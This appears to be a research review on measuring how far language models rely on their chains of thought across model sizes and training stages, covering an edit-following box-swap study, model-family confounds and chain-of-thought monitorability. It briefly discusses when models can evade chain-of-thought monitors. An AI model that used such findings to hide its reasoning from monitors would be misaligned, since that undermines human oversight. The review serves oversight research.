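Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, uses the answers of many test-takers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies its simplest form, the Rasch model, to the answers of many language models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a version with two parameters for each question:

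$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.702\,a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates more able models from less able ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If $a_j$ is 1, the probability is 85% for a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty and 15% for a model whose ability is one unit below it.

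A scaling study would fit this formula to answers given without chain-of-thought, then compare models on questions they are estimated to be equally likely to answer correctly. This uses the data better than simple grouping does when a model guesses. If a weak model answers a question correctly and nearly all stronger models get it wrong, the formula treats the question as hard and the weak model's success as luck.

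However, the method needs many models. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations show that the error in the difficulty estimates is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking one model repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't replace having more models, so a study of six sizes from one family would also need answers from many other models. Related models also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the estimates less certain than the standard formulas suggest.

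If a model's probabilities for each option are available, researchers can use the probability of the correct option instead of a right-or-wrong score. In one simulation, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the difficulty estimates slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong scores. But mixing the formats is risky, because right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher estimates of ability for the 22 real models with both kinds of data. A study that had probabilities for its small open models and only answers for its large closed ones would exaggerate the difference in ability between them.

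The fit can also be worst on the subjects where chain-of-thought helps most. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the formula separately to each MMLU subject, using up to 6,544 models. Average discrimination was 1.93 for high-school government and politics but only 0.16 for high-school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had no discrimination. Estimated ability is therefore a poor predictor of which maths questions a model will get right. The models answered without written reasoning, so many may have been guessing. The formula also makes no allowance for guessing, so it predicts a success rate near zero on the hardest questions, although random choice among four options would give 25%.

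For a study of one or two model families, tasks with adjustable difficulty are the best main test. Comparing groups with equal no-CoT accuracy is the best way to check the results on ordinary questions. Item response theory is worth adding only if hundreds of models' answers to the same questions are already available.

### The box-swap study

Xin's October 2026 study is the clearest attempt so far to measure reliance across model sizes on a task with an adjustable number of steps. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and each step swaps the contents of two boxes. If the boxes start as A, B, C, D, swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B, A, C, D, and then swapping boxes 2 and 3 gives B, C, A, D. The study uses 300 problems at each of six lengths: 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24 swaps.

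The prompt includes three worked examples, and the model has to restate the swap and the contents of all four boxes at every step. Xin adopted this format after small models scored close to zero in pilots with five unlabelled boxes. The aim was to test whether models can track the letters, not whether they can follow a layout.

Each model answers every problem with a chain of thought, then without one, and then by continuing from a chain in which Xin has altered one arrangement. In the example, B, A, C, D might become D, A, C, B. Swapping boxes 2 and 3 then gives D, C, A, B, so a model that relies on the written step should give that answer. The follows-edit rate is the share of runs in which the model's answer follows from the altered step.

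The 25 models are Qwen3 at five sizes, each in a base and a post-trained version, three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, eight versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training, and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. These are the results for the post-trained Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models:

| Model | No-CoT accuracy, 2 swaps | Accuracy with a chain, 24 swaps | Follows-edit rate | Follows-edit rate, correct up to the edit |
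|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9% | 3% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23% | 45% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46% | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 69% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 4% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 30% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 1% | 29% | 43% |
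| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 42% | 73% | 76% |

The follows-edit rate rises with model size in all three families. The base Qwen3 models, which are not in the table, go from 16% to 97%. Most of the rise occurs below 4 billion parameters, and a fitted S-shaped curve reaches its midpoint at about 1 billion.

The follows-edit rate also tracks ability closely. Xin measures step accuracy, the share of unedited chains that are correct up to the place where the edit would go. Across all 25 models, step accuracy correlates with the follows-edit rate at 0.99. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B have almost the same step accuracy (93% and 94%) and the same follows-edit rate, although the Gemma model is more than twice as large.

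Ability may not explain the whole trend. Among the 12 models with step accuracy of at least 50%, size still had a correlation of 0.80 with the follows-edit rate on problems where the model's own chain was correct up to the edit. Xin concludes that larger models depend more on their steps even when small models get the steps right.

Without a chain of thought, those 12 models averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements.

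### How well the box-swap results hold up

The evidence that these models need a chain from four swaps onwards is strong. Every problem has an even number of swaps, which can reach only 12 of the 24 arrangements. A model that had worked out only which 12 were possible would score about 8%, and none did. Llama 3.2 3B is a doubtful case because it scored 0.2%, far below chance. It probably failed to give its answer in the required form. If so, its score doesn't show what it could work out without a chain. A scaling study has to check for such failures, because they make a task look harder for one model than it is.

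The evidence that size matters beyond ability is much weaker. Restricting the comparison to correct chains ensures only that the steps before the edit are right, but a model must also get every later step right to follow the edit. Qwen3 1.7B solves 45% of the 24-swap problems, which corresponds to about 97% accuracy on each swap. If it treated an edited step exactly like one of its own, and the edit came halfway through on average, it would carry the edit through to the answer about 84% of the time. The observed rate was 85%. The same calculation gives almost 100% for Qwen3 14B, which also matches its observed rate. The calculation is rough, since it gives 77% for Gemma 3 4B, whose observed rate was 85%. But it shows that the two Qwen3 models could rely on their chains equally and still have different follows-edit rates.

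The paper's results table supports this explanation. Among the 12 more able models, the rate on correct chains correlates more strongly with accuracy on 24-swap problems (0.91) than with size, so the restriction didn't hold ability fixed. In Xin's favour, the post-trained Qwen3 8B was less accurate than the 4B model on 24-swap problems but followed edits slightly more often, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

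A fairer test would divide the follows-edit rate by how often the same model finishes correctly from its own unedited step, with the same number of swaps left. A ratio near 1 at every size would mean small models rely on their chains as much as large ones and only make more mistakes afterwards. Xin has released the models' outputs, so anyone could calculate the ratio without rerunning the models.

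This problem also shows that matching models on no-CoT accuracy isn't always enough. With four or more swaps, the able models match almost perfectly on it because they all score at chance, but they still differ greatly in how well they can use a chain. The rise in the follows-edit rate counts as a direct effect of size if only no-CoT accuracy is held fixed, but it may disappear if the ability to use a chain is held fixed too.

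The results have several other limits:

- They come from one artificial task and one type of edit. A model might follow an arrangement of letters but question a doubtful claim in a medical case.
- The largest models already score close to 100%, so the measure can't register any further rise. Nor can the study show whether reliance falls in models that can do longer problems internally.
- Xin turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.
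- Xin compressed the models that didn't fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics processor. Compression lowered the follows-edit rate of Qwen3 4B from 91% to 87%, so it probably made the rise with size look slightly smaller than it is.
- Xin is the only author, which makes an independent replication more important. It would be cheap, because the code is public and all the runs fit on that one processor.

### How reliance could both rise and fall with size

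Xin's results are consistent with the decline that Lanham and colleagues reported, because the tasks differ. Larger models could answer many of the exam questions in the 2023 study without a chain of thought, but no model up to 14 billion parameters could solve box-swap problems with four or more swaps without one. Xin expects reliance on the chain to fall eventually for two-swap problems, because larger models can increasingly solve them without it.

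The measures also differ, which alone could produce opposite trends. The post-trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the edit in 99.6% of 1,800 problems, so it failed to do so in at most eight. Even if all eight were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed the edit in at least 97% of those, yet it could solve 58% of them without a chain of thought.

The model would look much less reliant on its chain by the same-answer measure, even on the same two-swap problems. It is always right with a chain, so its answers with and without one would match on the 58% it can solve directly. A smaller model that solves fewer directly would usually have a lower same-answer rate, if it is also right with a chain. Reliance would then appear to fall with size, while the follows-edit rate stayed high or rose.

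The same-answer rate is closer to measuring whether the model needed the chain, while the follows-edit rate measures what the model does with a chain when it has one. Whether the model needs the chain may matter more for monitoring. Xin summarises Emmons and colleagues (2025) as arguing that models struggle to evade monitors when the task requires a chain, because necessary reasoning is harder to leave out. A model that follows 97% of edits on two-swap problems could still solve many of those problems without writing out its working.

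## Which model families let size vary while training stays the same?

A trend with model size is hard to interpret if the larger models also had different training. For two models to have been trained in the same way, five things have to match:

- the data, meaning the same text in the same order
- the number of training tokens
- the architecture, apart from the number and width of the layers
- the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and so affects both how hard arithmetic is and how long a chain looks
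- the post-training, meaning the same examples, stages and rewards

The closest match is the Pythia suite, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of research. Its eight model sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text, in the same order and with the same batch size.

Even these models don't have identical training settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. A rate that suits a small model can make a large one's training unstable, so using one rate for all would put some sizes at a disadvantage. Choosing every model's settings by the same rule makes more sense than requiring the settings themselves to match.

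A study of reasoning should check depth separately from parameter count and report both, because depth limits how many dependent steps a model can do internally. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers (16) than its 410-million one (24). In Qwen3, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models both have 36 layers, and in Xin's letter puzzle their post-trained versions solved almost the same share of two-swap problems without a chain of thought. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion models also have equal depth (28 layers), but the larger one solved more than twice as many, so depth isn't the whole explanation.

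### Same tokens, or same tokens per parameter?

Suppose a developer trains models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Both could read 1 trillion tokens, which gives the small model 1,000 tokens per parameter and the large one 100. Or both could get 100 tokens per parameter, in which case the small model reads only 100 billion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, is

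$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The large model uses 10 times as much compute as the small one in the first experiment and 100 times as much in the second.

The two experiments can give different answers about faithfulness. If models learn to use written steps mainly from worked solutions, the large model in the second experiment could rely more on its chain of thought simply because it was trained on ten times as many solutions. Training both models on the same number of tokens removes this difference, but the small model is then closer to its limit, while the large one could still improve a lot with more text. The comparison may therefore understate what the extra parameters can do.

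Training every model on the same number of tokens isolates size better than fixing the number of tokens per parameter, which is closer to testing what happens when a developer scales up everything together. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) matches its training runs by the number of words seen and calls this fixed-recipe scaling. It doesn't treat the results as compute-optimal curves, which would show the best use of each compute budget.

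Researchers can approximate the second experiment with Pythia because the suite includes 154 checkpoints, or copies saved during training, for each model. The finished 12-billion-parameter model was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, a ratio the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached after 35 billion tokens. The match is imperfect because a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually performs worse than a model whose training schedule was designed to end at that point.

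### The families compared

The details for Pythia, OLMo and Qwen3 come from their developers' reports. Entries marked "reportedly" are worth confirming in the developers' documentation before a study relies on them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Training tokens | Released stages | Main departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | 300B at every size | Base, with checkpoints | Learning rate and ratio of depth to width vary |
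| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T, 4.05T, 5.6T, 6.6T | Base, with checkpoints; each post-training stage | Tokens, mid-training and instruction data vary |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T, 5.5T in pretraining | Base, with checkpoints; each post-training stage | Only two sizes; separate reasoning data for each |
| Qwen3 (dense) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 36T at every size | Base up to 14B; post-trained | Larger models taught every size below 32B |
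| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Rise with size, reportedly from 2T to 14T | Base; post-trained | Reportedly distilled during pretraining |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | Rise with size, reportedly from up to 9T to about 15T | Base; post-trained | Separate releases; 1B and 3B reportedly pruned from the 8B |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (Qwen2.5) | 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | Qwen2.5's pretraining plus R1's outputs | Post-trained | One teacher for all; starting models reportedly differ |
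| gpt-oss | 21B (3.6B active), 117B (5.1B active) | Exact count undisclosed | Post-trained | Only two sizes; active parameters barely differ |

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for OLMo 2, but its models differ in more than size, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes. The larger models were trained on more tokens in total but fewer per parameter, from about 580 at 7 billion parameters to 210 at 32 billion. The family therefore fits neither an experiment that holds total tokens fixed nor one that holds tokens per parameter fixed. The 32-billion-parameter model also uses a different attention mechanism.

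The differences in mid-training, a short stage on selected data after the main pretraining, matter more for chains of thought. The final 7-billion-parameter model is the average of three mid-training runs that each used a set of mathematical text once. The 13- and 32-billion models are averages of four runs, which used the same set two or four times. Much of that text is worked problems, so the larger models were trained more on writing steps. The instruction data also differ, with the 7- and 13-billion models sharing one set and the 1- and 32-billion models sharing a filtered version.

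The Olmo 3 release (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025) includes nearly everything a study would want, including a version trained to reason at length and one trained to answer briefly. The larger model was pretrained on slightly fewer tokens, though, and the developers released separate sets of reasoning data for the two sizes. The reinforcement learning may also have differed in difficulty. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a filter that removed prompts the model already answered too reliably, which leaves harder prompts for a more capable model.

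Training can also differ between versions of the same model family. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 reasoning model had extra reinforcement learning, and it has no 7-billion-parameter equivalent. Young's hint study compared Olmo 3.1 at 32 billion parameters with Olmo 3 at 7 billion, so some of the difference in disclosure may come from the extra training rather than from size.

Qwen3 has the most uniform pretraining of the capable families. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), models of all sizes were trained on about 36 trillion tokens with the same tokenizer, and the developers predicted the best learning rate and batch size for each model. However, outsiders can't check the data or the order in which it was used.

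Training differences between model sizes are harder to work around in Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Xin notes that the larger models in both families were trained on more tokens. If Meta did make its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models by pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, they inherited weights from the 8-billion-parameter model. Comparing them with that model would then partly test what pruning preserves.

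*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) introduces Chinese-Pythia, which follows Pythia's design. Its five models range from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and share an architecture, a tokenizer and 30 billion tokens of Chinese training text. The suite is as controlled as Pythia, but it is unlikely to be much use for studying step-by-step reasoning because its models were trained on a tenth as many tokens and the largest is much smaller than Pythia's.

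### When a large model teaches the small ones

Distillation is the easiest departure to miss, because it leaves the architecture and the pretraining tokens unchanged. Qwen3's two flagship models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages of post-training that included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The smaller models learned from larger ones instead:

1. Each student trained on responses that teacher models had written, both with and without long reasoning.
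2. The student then wrote its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter model.

This took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process, so developers have a strong reason to keep doing it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach for the small models in a later family that also handles images.

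Several comparisons of faithfulness across model sizes include models distilled from larger ones. Hase and Potts found that Qwen3 models with 4 and 235 billion parameters scored the same on disclosure, but the smaller model may have learned its way of reasoning from the larger. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became more informative across six Qwen3 sizes, but only the largest model had the full post-training. In *Reasoning Theater*, probes performed about equally well on R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all distilled from the same teacher. These comparisons don't show that distillation caused the results, but they can't rule it out.

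A teacher could hide a trend or create one. The figures below are invented disclosure rates for three sizes:

| Disclosure rate | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trend, before distillation | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| After learning from a teacher at 60% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| No trend, before distillation | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After learning from a teacher at 70% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

In the top half, every student closes three quarters of the gap to its teacher, which shrinks the difference between the small and large models from 40 points to 10. In the bottom half, the small model closes a quarter of the gap, the medium model half and the large model three quarters, so disclosure rises with size only because larger students copy their teachers better.

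A student's reliance on its chain of thought could change too. If the teacher skips steps it can do internally, a small student that copies it will leave out steps it needed to write. A large student that copies a very thorough teacher may write out steps it could have done internally. In both cases the chain's length depends on the teacher, so truncating the chain partly tests how well the teacher's level of detail suits the student.

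When distillation happens only in post-training, researchers can test the base models to check whether it caused a trend. Xin's follows-edit rate also rises with size in the Qwen3 base models, so distillation in post-training can't have created that trend. Qwen3 32B can't be checked this way because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, it has no released base model. The check also wouldn't work for Gemma 3 or the small Llama models if their developers used distillation during pretraining.

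Base models are also trained on text from other models. Qwen3's pretraining data include text generated by earlier Qwen models, and Olmo 3's mid-training data include reasoning traces. Every size is trained on this material, so it is less of a problem than using a separate teacher for the small models, but larger models may still learn more of its style.

### Which count of size to use

For dense models, which use every parameter on every token, Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out embedding parameters when measuring size. This matters most for small models. Embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the smallest Pythia model, so the largest is about 170 times its size by total parameters but 600 times by non-embedding parameters. Model names can also mislead. By Xin's count, the Gemma and Llama models labelled 1B have 0.70 and 0.97 billion non-embedding parameters, respectively.

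The size of a mixture-of-experts model, such as gpt-oss or the largest Qwen3, can be given as total parameters or as active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. The two counts differ because each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them (8 of 128 in Qwen3's versions). Active parameters measure the computation for each token, while total parameters are closer to a measure of how much the model can store.

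Neither total nor active parameter count alone predicts a mixture-of-experts model's ability well. Before post-training, the Qwen3 model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters scores 81.4% on MMLU and 91.8% on GSM8K, compared with 81.1% and 92.5% for the dense 14-billion-parameter model. On these benchmarks, the mixture-of-experts model performs like a dense model whose size lies between its two counts.

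For reliance, active parameters and depth are the more natural measures of size, because the question is how much a model can work out without writing. It is less clear whether total or active parameters should matter for disclosure. Switching between the two counts can change the conclusion, as it did for Young's twelve models. The safest approach is to fit the trend to dense models and then show where each mixture-of-experts model falls under both counts. The two gpt-oss models can't support a trend on their own, since the larger has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller but only 1.4 times the active parameters.

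Training compute is a better axis than model size when token counts differ between sizes, or when the question is how increasing training compute affects faithfulness. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model is 4.6 times the size of the 7-billion one but used about 7.4 times the compute. If every size is trained on the same number of tokens, as in Pythia and Qwen3's pretraining, compute rises roughly in proportion to size and adds little information.

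Compute also has weaknesses as an axis. A small model trained on many tokens and a large one trained on few can have the same compute but very different depth. The estimate $6ND$ leaves out what a distilled model gained from its teacher and what a pruned model kept from its parent, so these models would appear to have learned a great deal from very little training.

### The most uniform families are often too weak

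Pythia's models are too weak for the tasks, though the family would otherwise be the obvious choice. Bentham and colleagues' post-trained Pythia models barely beat guessing at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed so poorly. The larger Pythia models may manage very short sums, but a study of reasoning needs tasks on which a chain of thought helps.

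OLMo 2 is in between. It failed the box-swap task but can still solve some multi-step problems. From the smallest size to the largest, the final post-trained models solve 68%, 85%, 87% and 88% of GSM8K problems, and 21%, 33%, 39% and 50% of MATH, a harder set of competition problems. MATH is better for comparing sizes because the three largest models score within three points of each other on GSM8K, and mid-training included the GSM8K training problems.

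Pooling model families on one size axis would mix differences in training with the effect of size. Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model scores 60% on GSM8K, more than Llama 3's 8-billion base model (55%) and far more than Gemma 3's 1-billion one (2%). But on Xin's letter puzzle, the post-trained 0.6-billion Qwen3 model got the steps before the edit right in 23% of its chains, compared with 85% for Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that Qwen3's pretraining had a stage with extra mathematics and synthetic data, which helps with school arithmetic more than with unfamiliar puzzles.

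The Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters are the best main series. They come in five sizes, were all trained on the same number of tokens, and did not go through post-training distillation. The larger ones are also capable enough to produce long chains of thought. OLMo 2 is a good second family because researchers can inspect its data, although its training recipe varies more across sizes. A trend that appears in both families would be hard to attribute to one developer's choices. The post-trained Qwen3 models are still worth testing, but a flat or rising trend among them needs to be confirmed in the base models.

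### Training a small suite from scratch

Researchers who train their own models can control everything, but they face the same trade-off. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) retrained Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and reports about 530, 1,140 and 2,730 GPU-hours for them. At $2 per GPU-hour, all three would cost less than $9,000. Researchers could afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds, but the models would be too weak for ordinary reasoning tasks.

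A capable suite would cost far more to train. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 project at $2.75 million, also at $2 a GPU-hour. Its main pretraining run took a little under a million GPU-hours. Scaling that run's cost by the compute formula gives about $670,000 to pretrain four models, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens each. OLMo 2's smaller models had about that much training and still failed the box-swap task, so the new models might not be able to do the experiment either. Training them on as many tokens as Qwen3 would raise the cost to about $6 million.

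Generating examples for post-training adds to this. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that producing Olmo 3's synthetic data took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of processor. That data is public, so a new suite could reuse it and train every model size on the same examples.

Training small models on the test task itself needs less compute. Researchers could generate millions of box-swap problems, some with worked steps and some with only the answer, and train models that differ only in width or depth. Even very small models might then learn to track the letters, and the experiment could show when added layers allow a model to skip the written steps. But the researchers would be teaching the behaviour they want to measure. Models that have only seen flawless worked steps may follow any step they read, and changing the share of answer-only examples could affect their reliance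 on the chain as much as changing their size. Researchers can use such a suite to test whether a proposed mechanism works, but not to measure how strongly it acts in models trained on ordinary text.

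## How can the effects of post-training and reasoning length be separated from size?

Post-training and chain-of-thought length can both vary with model size, even when a developer pretrains every size in the same way. Researchers can separate the effect of post-training from that of size by using a crossed design, testing every size at every training stage. The usual stages are the base model, the instruction-tuned model and the model after reinforcement learning.

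These invented reliance scores show why a study needs all the combinations:

| Stage | 2B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| Instruction-tuned | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Reinforcement learning lowers reliance by 15 points in the smallest model and 23 in the largest, but reliance doesn't fall with size at any training stage. Researchers who tested only the 2-billion-parameter base model and the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-trained one would see reliance fall from 50% to 40%, and could wrongly conclude that larger models rely less on their chains.

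A regression can estimate both effects from the full table:

$$F=\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 I+\beta_3 R+\beta_4\,sI+\beta_5\,sR+\varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is a model's score and $s$ is the number of times its size has doubled from 8 billion parameters, so $s$ is −2, 0 and 2 for the three sizes. $I$ is 1 for models that have had instruction tuning, $R$ is 1 for those that have also had reinforcement learning, and both are otherwise 0. $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

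| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Score of the 8B base model | 54% |
| $\beta_1$ | Change per doubling in base models | +2 points |
| $\beta_2$ | Effect of instruction tuning at 8B | +5 points |
| $\beta_3$ | Further effect of reinforcement learning at 8B | −19 points |
| $\beta_4$ | How much instruction tuning changes the size trend | 0 |
| $\beta_5$ | How much reinforcement learning changes the size trend | −2 points per doubling |

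The last two coefficients are the size-by-stage interactions. In this example, reinforcement learning cancels the rise with size. A regression without the interactions would give a single slope of 1.3 points per doubling, which is wrong for every stage.

A straight line also can't describe a percentage over a wide range of sizes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* estimates that faithfulness rises by 11.9 points per doubling in size, which would take a model from 0% to 107% in nine doublings. The paper also fits a curve in which each doubling in size doubles the odds of a faithful explanation, so a score of 20% would rise to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. This form suits most faithfulness scores better.

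Post-training may change reliance by making a model better at the task, so these coefficients are total effects. To estimate direct effects, researchers have to match task difficulty across all combinations of size and stage. They should also put the same worked examples in every prompt, because base models often need examples to produce a usable chain of thought, and a difference in prompts could look like an effect of training.

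### Base and post-trained models on the box-swap task

Xin's study is the closest to a crossed design, with five Qwen3 sizes at two stages. The rates below count only problems on which the model's own chain was correct up to the edit:

| Model | Follows edit, base | Follows edit, post-trained | Step accuracy, base | Step accuracy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39% | 44% | 22% | 23% |
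| 1.7B | 58% | 86% | 53% | 93% |
| 4B | 93% | 91% | 97% | 96% |
| 8B | 93% | 94% | 98% | 89% |
| 14B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The base and post-trained models differ by less than 3 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and above. The only large gap is at 1.7 billion parameters, where post-training also made the model much better at tracking the letters. Xin concludes that post-training affects reliance only by improving ability where the base model is weak.

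A straight-line fit to these ten rates gives a rise of about 13 points per doubling in the base models and an interaction of −2.4 points. Without the 1.7-billion-parameter pair, the interaction shrinks to −0.6, so that one pair produces most of the apparent difference between the two size trends.

On this task, the small gaps among the larger models are good evidence that post-training didn't greatly reduce reliance on the chain of thought. They are much weaker evidence that post-training couldn't increase it, since the base models already followed 93–97% of edits. We can also learn little about reinforcement learning from the post-trained row, because Xin switched off the thinking mode and the developers distilled these sizes from larger models.

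### Training type against scale

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks predicts faithfulness better than size does. They tested 16 models, most of them large commercial or open-weight ones, on up to six tasks. Their measure has two parts. Necessity is the share of sentences in the chain whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. The combined score is

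$$SLRC=\text{necessity}\times(1-\text{sufficiency})$$

On GSM8K, o4-mini's necessity was 87.5% and its sufficiency 1.7%, which gives a score of 0.86. These are some of the other results on that task:

| Model | Group in the paper | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reinforcement-trained | 88% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Reinforcement-trained | 91% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reinforcement-trained | 93% | 7% |
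| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking, not reinforcement-trained | 89% | 11% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Thinking, not reinforcement-trained | 16% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 9% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 4% | 93% |
| Small models, 0.8B to 8B (average) | None | 55% | 14% |

The groups don't support the conclusion well. The two DeepSeek-R1 models are Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1, so they learned from the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty also acknowledge that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and that they classified it by its behaviour. That makes the argument circular, because they placed Grok-4 in the group that should score low under the theory partly because it scored low.

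They argue that size can't be the explanation because the 32-billion-parameter R1 model scores higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion. But those two models differ in both size and training, like the two models in the invented example. The small models also had higher necessity than every large general-purpose model in the table, so the data are compatible with reliance falling as size increases. A better comparison is between MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, which both use 10 billion active parameters. On a film-review task, necessity was 37% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 0% for Qwen3.5-122B, so active parameter count can't be the only factor that affects it.

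o4-mini's results on the film reviews also have a problem. The only possible answers are positive and negative, so random guessing would match the original answer half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when given the review and one sentence of its reasoning. Many runs probably produced no readable answer, perhaps because the model's hidden reasoning used up the output limit, and the necessity test would count such failures as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty report catching a similar error on a news task, where correcting the code that reads answers cut Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

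Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, made a cleaner comparison by testing different training stages of the same model. They inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's chain and let the model continue. To count as faithful on an item, the model's reasoning had to agree with its answer both with and without the insertion, unless it explicitly explained the change, and the insertion had to change the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. These are the shares of items on which each version was faithful:

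| Stage | MiMo-7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 66% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46% | 51% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, lowered the score by 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo. In MiMo, reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning made almost no difference, so its effect seems to depend on the earlier training. The comparisons with the Olmo base model are less reliable because they use fewer test items. An item counts only if the inserted reasoning contradicts the model's original position, which was true of 42% of items for the base model and at least 70% for the other two.

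Part of the fall in faithfulness may reflect greater ability. If a model silently corrects the inserted flaw, Han and colleagues count it as unfaithful because its answer doesn't agree with the preceding reasoning. A model that openly corrects the flaw and returns to its original conclusion also fails their test, because the conclusion hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could make both kinds of correction more common.

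The same study compares sizes, but only among post-trained models. Faithfulness rose from 42% to 73% between Qwen3 8B and 32B, and fell from 32% to 28% between the two gpt-oss models. It differed by 3 points or less within each of two pairs of distilled R1 models. On one task, Qwen3 8B scored 3%, and many of its original outputs had an empty thinking section. Without that task, the gap between the two Qwen3 models narrows from 31 points to about 23. This is still larger than either effect of reinforcement learning, but the two models also had different post-training, so the study can't show whether size or post-training matters more.

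### How monitorability changes during reinforcement learning

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models through further reinforcement learning: a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and Qwen3-4B. Both could already reason at length. The rewards depended only on correct answers and format. To measure monitorability, the researchers used a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an earlier paper by Guan and colleagues:

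$$\text{g-mean}^2=TPR\times TNR$$

$TPR$ is again the monitor's hit rate, and $TNR$ is 1 minus its false alarm rate. This score is the square of the measure that Hase and Potts used, so their 35% corresponds to about 12% here. Flagging half the cases at random scores 25%, so a low positive score can mean that the chain gave the monitor no useful information.

Monitorability usually rose early in training and then levelled off or fell slightly. With training data from every domain, it rose by an average of 15 points in the first 300 steps and another 9 by step 800. With mathematics data alone, it rose by an average of 11 points and then fell by 4. The early gains are probably exaggerated, because the researchers took the best result from the first 300 steps. The best of several noisy measurements would usually be higher than the starting point even if monitorability didn't change.

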